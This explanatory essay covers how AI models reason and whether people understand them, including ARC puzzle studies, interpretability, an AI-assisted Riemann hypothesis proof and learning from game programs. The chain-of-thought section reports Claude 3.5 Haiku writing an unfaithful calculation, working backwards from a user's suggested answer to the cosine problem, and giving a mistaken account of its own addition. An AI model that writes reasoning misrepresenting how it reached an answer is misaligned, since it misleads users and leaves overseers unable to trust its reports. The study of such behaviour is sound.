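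People can also be wrong about their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason. But people's reports can be accurate. When children told Siegler whether they had counted or remembered the answer to a sum, the time they had taken usually fitted what they said. An AI's account of its method therefore needs the same kind of independent check as a person's.

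### Solving puzzles by the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether models that solve abstract puzzles find the rule the designers intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles in the format of the first ARC-AGI test, each about a simple concept such as inside and outside or top and bottom. The researchers asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the final grid, and compared them with people who had done the same in an earlier experiment.

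The models saw each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by these arbitrary digits, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, but used a rule about the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers.

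| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |

The comparison with people is rough. People saw coloured pictures, so the digits could not have misled them. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and they had no rules for people's incorrect grids. Deciding whether a rule matches the intended one takes judgement, although any two team members agreed about 85% of the time.

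It is also uncertain whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined, but a match shows only that the rule could have produced the answer. For example, carrying the 1 gives 95 for 36 + 59, but Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 95 without doing that.

Another experiment avoided this problem by not relying on explanations. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for colors with ten symbols, such as & for 2, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the first ARC-AGI test and from about 23% to 15% on the second. The change should matter little to someone who has grasped a rule about shapes, so the drop suggests that the model relied partly on superficial cues in the digits. It may also have found unfamiliar rows of symbols harder to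 read. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and later models have scored much higher on the standard versions of both tests.

When the models received pictures instead of digits, they made the opposite error. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. Marking only the answers would underestimate what the model had grasped in this case.

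Another way to detect a partly wrong rule is to test it many times. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. They tested only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

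If the model's mistakes had been random and spread evenly over the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it probably found a fully correct rule for a good number of them. For many others, it either had a rule that worked on only some grids or couldn't apply a correct rule reliably.

Too few examples may be part of the reason. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small model from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and for 58% when given 24. The extra examples presumably eliminated rules that fitted the first three by accident. People usually need only a few examples, perhaps because they already expect rules to be about objects. Beger and colleagues found that people's rules more often contained words such as "shape" and "line", while the models' rules more often contained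 words such as "pixel" and "row".

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles. They measured how often two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar representations than two puzzles with different operations. Chance would give 50%. In the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73% for operations and 65% for the designers' concepts, such as inside and outside. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike reduced the figure for operations by two percentage points, so the model was not simply grouping similar pictures.

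The model had therefore formed general categories that people can easily name, but they were not quite the ones the designers had in mind. The researchers have not yet tested whether the model uses these categories to solve the puzzles. They also didn't study how people group the same puzzles, so their result can't show whether people would group them differently.

### Writing the steps down

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new word becomes part of its input, so the model gets another pass through all its layers for every word. That makes long chains of steps possible again. In the parity task, a model can write the running result after each bit, so it needs only the last result and the next bit to continue. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to work this way and to give more weight to recent symbols. These models remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on unusual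 numbers of 1s. This method is slower, because 1,024 bits take at least 1,024 passes instead of one.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to solve some problems of this kind from written reasoning steps. How well it solves longer problems depends on the problems' algebraic structure.

Written steps can also let a model learn a problem that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose the answer is the parity of 12 particular bits out of 25, and the model has to find which 12. There are about 5.2 million possibilities. A guess with 11 of the right bits and one missing predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. If the training examples also show the running result after each relevant bit, the model can find the bits one at a time. Tsilivis, Joshi and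 colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, tried this with a simple neural network. It failed to learn from the answers alone but succeeded when they began with the intermediate results and removed them one by one. By the end, it could give the answer directly.

They ran a similar experiment on transformers, using a task like tracking a clock hand through 15 to 25 moves of different sizes. Transformers trained only on the final position failed, while those that wrote down every position succeeded, even on unfamiliar kinds of sequence. When the researchers gradually removed the written positions from training, many models learned to give the final position in one pass, but far fewer of these succeeded on unfamiliar kinds of sequence.

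Tsilivis and colleagues compare this to learning to drive. An experienced driver no longer thinks about each pedal, which is faster but can lead to mistakes when conditions change. Children go through a similar change when they stop counting and start remembering sums.

Even one-layer models sometimes learned the task, and making a model wider helped more than adding layers, so the transformers were not simply performing the old steps silently, one in each layer. Clocks with 11 or 13 hours were harder to learn than clocks with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A 15-hour clock can be replaced by a 3-hour clock and a 5-hour clock, since the positions of their two hands together determine the position of the 15-hour clock's hand. An 11-hour clock can't be split like this, but neither can a 16-hour clock, so the explanation is incomplete.

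Written reasoning helps less when the difficulty isn't in working through a chain of steps. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score from 68% to 77% when the puzzles were in digits, but with pictures the score stayed at 6% or 7%. The model often misjudged the size of the grid, and longer reasoning doesn't correct that error. When the model could also write and run programs to analyse the pictures, its score rose to 29% at medium effort.

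A written chain of reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt that included the user's own answer, 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine internally, but it wrote down 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get this value. When it instead had to find the square root of 0.64, it did use the square root of 64, as it had written.

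Written reasoning should be most informative when the model couldn't have solved the problem without it. If a model can follow 1,000 changes of state only by writing down each one, its answer must depend partly on the written states, and an error in one of them will normally affect the answer. When a model can do an easy sum in a single pass, its explanation may be unrelated to the method it used.

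### Where models resemble people

Some processes inside models look more human than Claude's way of adding. The Anthropic researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the question did not mention it. Those features then activated others for further symptoms of the condition, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision.

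When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's question changed to one about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder that it had also represented. A doctor might likewise go from symptoms to a likely diagnosis and then to a symptom that would confirm it. But this was a textbook case, and the researchers found that in general the model seemed to use many rules of thumb side by side, some less medically sound than others.

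Models can also predict what people will do. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the purpose.

However, a model can predict people's choices well without using the same method. Critics reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Others replaced the description of a task with an instruction to give the same response every time, yet the model often continued to predict what people had chosen under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in their earlier choices, a superficial cue that an ordinary test of prediction would reward.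 If people think as they do because of their limits, as Griffiths argues, a model without those limits may imitate their choices by a different method.

Neuroscientists have also found similarities between networks and brains. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. They had not trained the networks to match neurons. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the brain activity of people reading or listening.

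Researchers usually make such comparisons by fitting a formula that combines thousands of measurements from the network to match the brain recordings. The network and the brain can correlate for uninteresting reasons when both respond to the same sentences. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined data from several language studies. They found that recordings made close together in time resemble one another, and that under a common way of dividing the data, a measure based only on this resemblance predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

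Networks whose activity resembles the brain's can also use different information than people do. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that when a picture combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, standard image networks tended to answer "elephant", while people answered "cat". Similar activity is some evidence of similar processing, but a stronger test uses cases where two possible methods give different answers.

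### How much researchers can read

The studies of addition and diagnosis belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the field's successes and setbacks. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, with little success. In 2023 they began to match concepts to combinations of neurons, called features, which worked well in very small models. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different results from the same model, and many features had turned out to be less specific than their labels suggested. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

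Anthropic's addition study was among the most detailed of its kind, but the company wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Some teams have changed their goals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now measures its progress on specific safety problems in current models.

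Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire has since argued that researchers gave up the early search for single neurons too soon. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Some researchers at OpenAI called this a historic moment. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. *The Beauty of Something Grown* agrees that a solution is "very far" away, and quotes Anthropic's Chris Olah, who warned that much of what happens in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

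If Cammarata is right, researchers can label most of a network's parts, but they still have to work out how the parts interact. In the addition study, a label such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" explained the answer only after the researchers had traced the feature's inputs and outputs. They did this for a single sum, and a model has billions of parameters.

Researchers also try to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. These translations need the same kind of check as Claude's account of its own arithmetic, because a fluent description may not match what happened inside the model. Researchers can test a translation by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's answer changes accordingly, as it did when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia.

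## What people have understood of AI's discoveries

People may understand an AI's discovery even if they can't follow what happened inside the AI. After AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers found simpler proofs within days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed a month later, has been much harder to understand.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

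Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number x. For a million, the formula gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. At a million, the hypothesis limits the error to 550.

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He proposed that all the inputs where the function equals zero, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on one line. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the formula, and a zero off the line would add a wave that grew too fast.

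On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version for a family of similar functions. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks.

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by using a polynomial with a zero at every solution and making each of those zeros count many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, including repeats, so if each solution counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions. Derivatives show how many times a zero counts. For example,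 the zero of (x − 3)² at 3 counts twice because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method did not seem to carry over to them.

Alpöge's idea was to replace the derivatives with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the note in which Alpöge credits Claude with finding how long the chain should be. Claude suggested about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a million lifts for a sum up to a trillion.

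Alpöge could explain this general plan, which was partly his own, but not much of what Claude had added. In a footnote, he admits that he is not yet an expert on those parts. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". He also expects the proof to become far simpler.

### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step against basic rules of logic. The kernel does this without understanding what the symbols mean, much like Searle in his room.

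Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four things to check about any proof verified in Lean: that the code states the right theorem, that it compiles, that it proves exactly that theorem, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, Alpöge's proof passed all four checks. He took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, rather than writing it himself. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written kernels accepted it.

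The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, where one independent kernel went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

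The checks established that the hypothesis is true, but not why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true."

A rival proof was written in ordinary mathematical language but failed, while the code Alpöge announced was correct even though nobody had read it through. According to Understanding AI, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced the rival proof on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. It was a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

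### Making the proof readable

Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he admitted on 23 November that this was a joke, but also that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact version proves the same theorems and is 99.6% shorter than the original, but at 40 lines a page it would still fill about 1,900 pages.

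*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and three main stages. The first shows that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a limit of roughly √x throughout long stretches of numbers, such as from a million to a billion. The second shows that a zero on one side of Riemann's line would push a sum above that limit. The third uses the symmetry of the zeta function to exclude zeros on the other side. Mathematicians understand the last two stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

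Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of that first stage, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Whole numbers show why this is useful. A number divisible by 1,000 that lies between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0.

Several people have tried to explain the rest, in accounts that are short partly because they leave out the hardest part. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University lists the steps it assumes without proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation, dated 2 December, that omits the key arithmetic bound.

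Longer accounts include one of 1,155 pages and one of 1,687. AI did much of the writing, and by the end of November nobody had independently reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz.

A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević concentrated on the hardest part of the proof. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, he said that at least ten summaries appeared within 24 hours of the announcement but covered only 15% to 20% of the proof. The most important idea was in the construction of a "theta tower", which the team had to uncover layer by layer. Dozens of AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. The team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, that the code had used without attribution.

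Slijepčević says experts now understand the key elements well, and a professional mathematician could check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years. He believes a much simpler proof exists. Mathematicians have several elegant proofs that are missing one or two pieces, and an idea from Claude's proof might supply one of them.

Understanding something includes being able to apply it to new cases. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to more families of functions, although its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean. The extension suggests that the proof contains reusable ideas, but it is weaker evidence that any person understands them, because AI did much of the work on nearly all these projects.

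### How widely the proof ranges

Mathematicians had told the neuroscientist Tony Zador that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human proofs do. Zador tested this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* by comparing five proofs that exist in Lean. AI helped find two, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People found the other three: Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

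With Claude's help, Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file to a field by the file's name and the names of the results in it. The Riemann proof came first on both of his measures. It covered 12 of the 35 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields.

The 12 is an "effective number", meaning that the steps are as spread out as if they were divided evenly among 12 fields, so the proof may touch more than 12. The file names are also a rough guide to the content, and Zador used an even rougher method for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the whole map.

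A larger problem is that the five proofs are of different theorems. Proving the Riemann hypothesis might require many fields of mathematics whether a human or an AI does it, and two AI proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the theorem. A fairer test would compare human and AI proofs of the same theorem.

Li, Zhou and colleagues did this with much easier theorems in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026). They had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. For each proposition, they compared the list of results the AI cited with the list in a standard English edition. Their similarity score is the number of results on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has five results and they share three, the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

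Different runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.68 on average against one another, but only about 0.37 against the human proofs. Part of this gap arose because Claude cited almost twice as many results as the human proofs did. Even if it had cited everything on the human lists, it would have scored only about 0.53. A more informative difference is that about 40% of AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs.

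Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same route as the human proof in 68% of cases, but in finer or coarser detail. It took a different route in 27% of cases, compared with 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. All three models tended to go back to the foundations where a person would cite an established theorem, so they used this shortcut less than they could have.

### Whether it was brute force

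Zador thinks Claude's approach looks like Deep Blue's against Kasparov. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching an enormous tree of possible arguments. An AI that has read the literature of every field can search more widely than a person.

The search was not brute force, although this comparison fits the breadth of the proof. If each line of the 76,000-line version required a choice between only two possibilities, there would be 2^76,000 combinations, a number with almost 23,000 digits. Alpöge and Claude could have tried only a tiny fraction of them in six weeks, so something must have guided them towards promising arguments. Alpöge says that an analogy with Stepanov's proof guided him at the start. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that current AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems, so outsiders can't tell how many dead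 ends Claude explored.

A search can skip nearly all the possibilities and still produce a result that nobody can understand. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied trios of whole numbers a, b and c for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They asked whether one can colour each number from 1 to n red or blue so that no such trio is all one colour. Their program proved that this is possible for n up to 7,824, but not for 7,825.

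There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, but the program needed to examine fewer than a trillion cases. By any measure based on how much search is saved, this was a very large shortcut. Yet the proof took up 200 terabytes and does not explain why the limit is 7,825.

The length of a proof is therefore weak evidence of how intelligently someone searched for it. The first version of a proof may also be much longer than it needs to be, as the Riemann code was. If the Riemann proof depends on a few ideas, such as the theta tower, it may even meet Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard of doing "more with less".

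### What a proof is for

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, and they would not call the Lean code a proof in the full sense. They acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but they think proofs are special because a reader can in principle check one without having to trust anyone else. People who rely on the 17 million lines of Lean code have to trust software.

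Under this human-centred definition of proof, Alpöge's argument would not have been a proof on 20 November but would become one once enough mathematicians understood it, even though its logic had not changed. Human proofs can also be too long for readers to check with confidence. Xataka recounts that twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and said only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

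Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but people do not yet fully understand why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want both proof and understanding. The number theorist Abhishek Saha said in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that people who understand the proof may be able to build new areas of mathematics on it.

In an August 2026 essay, Tao treats understanding as a later stage of mathematical work. He lists five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. In the last stage, a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least. AI is already speeding up the first two, so he expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can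 digest them. He warns that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody can explain.

First proofs by people are often hard to follow too. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved that the percentage error in the usual estimate for the number of primes below x approaches zero as x grows. Donald Newman found a much simpler proof in 1980, and Don Zagier later presented it in four pages. At that pace, mathematicians would have a short version of the Riemann proof in about 2110, but they have already made a lot of progress in two weeks.

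Zador argues that people feel they understand something when they can compress it into a theory small enough to run in their heads. Newton's law of gravity is an example, because one short rule covers both a falling apple and the moon's orbit. A theory too big to run in anyone's head may predict just as well without giving people that feeling.

The compression has to save time as well as space. A program a few pages long could produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by generating every possible text, shortest first, and printing the first one that Lean accepts as a proof. A person could understand the program completely, but it would take unimaginably long to run and would explain nothing about primes. Zador's phrase "run in your head" therefore matters more than the word "compression", because a person must be able to go through the steps of an explanation as well as remember it.

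Other mathematicians expect AI to supply the explanations. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that language models will provide the proofs that papers now leave "to the reader", in a form that people can read and computers can check. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett summarises, imagine AI agents that distil a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form suitable for people.

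Some evidence supports this. Tao reports a test in which four AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems, and experts judged the correctness and writing of their solutions. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The guides to the Riemann proof also relied heavily on AI.

But Tao also finds that AI often explains trivial steps at length and covers the most interesting ones too quickly. Very smooth writing can also be hard to learn from, because it doesn't show where the author struggled. When people write a proof, an unusually careful passage or an apology reveals the difficult parts, so the reader knows where to slow down.

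An AI's explanation of a theorem also differs from its explanation of its own thinking, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. In mathematics, an explanation can be useful even if the AI found the result in a different way, as long as it is correct, which readers can check without looking inside the model.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People have learned more directly from machines in board games, where they can test new ideas by playing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that human players did not already know.

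Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse alternatives. Each pattern was a candidate for a new concept, and most failed at least one of two tests. The first was whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn to choose the right moves by training on examples of the concept. The second was whether the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

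Four of the world's best grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for positions of the same kind, and finally tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 positions per stage, so the smallest improvement was a single extra position. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or luck. The study is still good evidence that experts can learn some ideas from a machine. It does not show that they could learn most of its ideas, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that a weaker program could not learn.

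The grandmasters learned from examples rather than verbal explanations. Krakauer and colleagues expect that people can pass on intelligent ideas in a few sentences, but some of what the grandmasters learned may be more like Chase and Simon's chunks, which players can recognise but not define.

### How human Go changed after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Tom Griffiths (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chances of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

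Players also began to make more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became better. One well-known change was invading a corner early in the game. Teachers used to tell beginners not to do this because it strengthened the opponent's position elsewhere, but later versions of AlphaGo did it often, and professionals soon followed.

A study like this can't prove that AI caused the improvement, although no other explanation fits the timing as well. It is also hard to tell how much the players understood. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves from the years around the release of the first strong Go programs that players could use at home. Play improved most early in the game, where memorising a program's recommendations also helps most because the same positions keep recurring. Part of the improvement may therefore come from players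 memorising what amounts to a small lookup table of moves.

Amateurs have learned from machines too. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program slowly surrounded a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo often failed to defend. No person had noticed this weakness, but people could learn to exploit it from a short description. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, studied the trick and in 2023 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

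### Why people can learn some discoveries and not others

The corner invasion and Pelrine's trick are shortcuts that a person can remember, but others are far too large. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program from 2020, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It often takes minutes to do what can take months or years in a laboratory, and in a blind test its typical error was about the width of an atom. It has about 93 million parameters. Reading them at one a second would take almost three years and would not make the reader any better at predicting protein shapes. Biologists can check AlphaFold 2's predictions by experiment, but they cannot learn to predict shapes the way it does.

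Some correct results may have no short explanation. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is provable. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of any provable statement's shortest proof, a program could do this by trying every text up to that length. So no such formula exists, and some short theorems must have only enormously long proofs. Nobody knows whether the result about colouring 7,825 numbers is one of them. If it is, the kind of mind that found it doesn't explain why people have failed to understand it.

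The definitions lead to different expectations about these three kinds of discovery:

| Standard for intelligence | Shortcut that people can learn | Shortcut too large for human memory | Correct result with no short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving computation | Intelligent, but only by chance small enough to learn | Intelligent, and likely to become more common | Intelligent if the search was short |
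| Few reusable ideas | Intelligent, and people should usually be able to learn it | Capable, not intelligent | At most capable |
| Human abilities | Counts if people value the task | Counts for that task, whether or not anyone understands it | Counts as solving a problem |
| Human thought process | Intelligent if the system found it as a person would | Not intelligent, since no person could work this way | Intelligent only if the search was humanlike |

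AlphaZero saves a great deal of search. Grandmasters can learn some of its concepts, but there are many that even a weaker copy of AlphaZero could not learn. People may therefore learn its best ideas without understanding how it plays as a whole.

It is too early to place the Riemann proof in the table. The original was too long for anyone to read, but most of its length was unnecessary. WIRED Japan reports that Saha expects mathematicians to reduce it to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000. Even that would be too much to hold in mind at once, though people have mastered long proofs before by dividing them into named parts. A proof of a few dozen pages would settle where it belongs, but failing to find one for years would not show that none exists.
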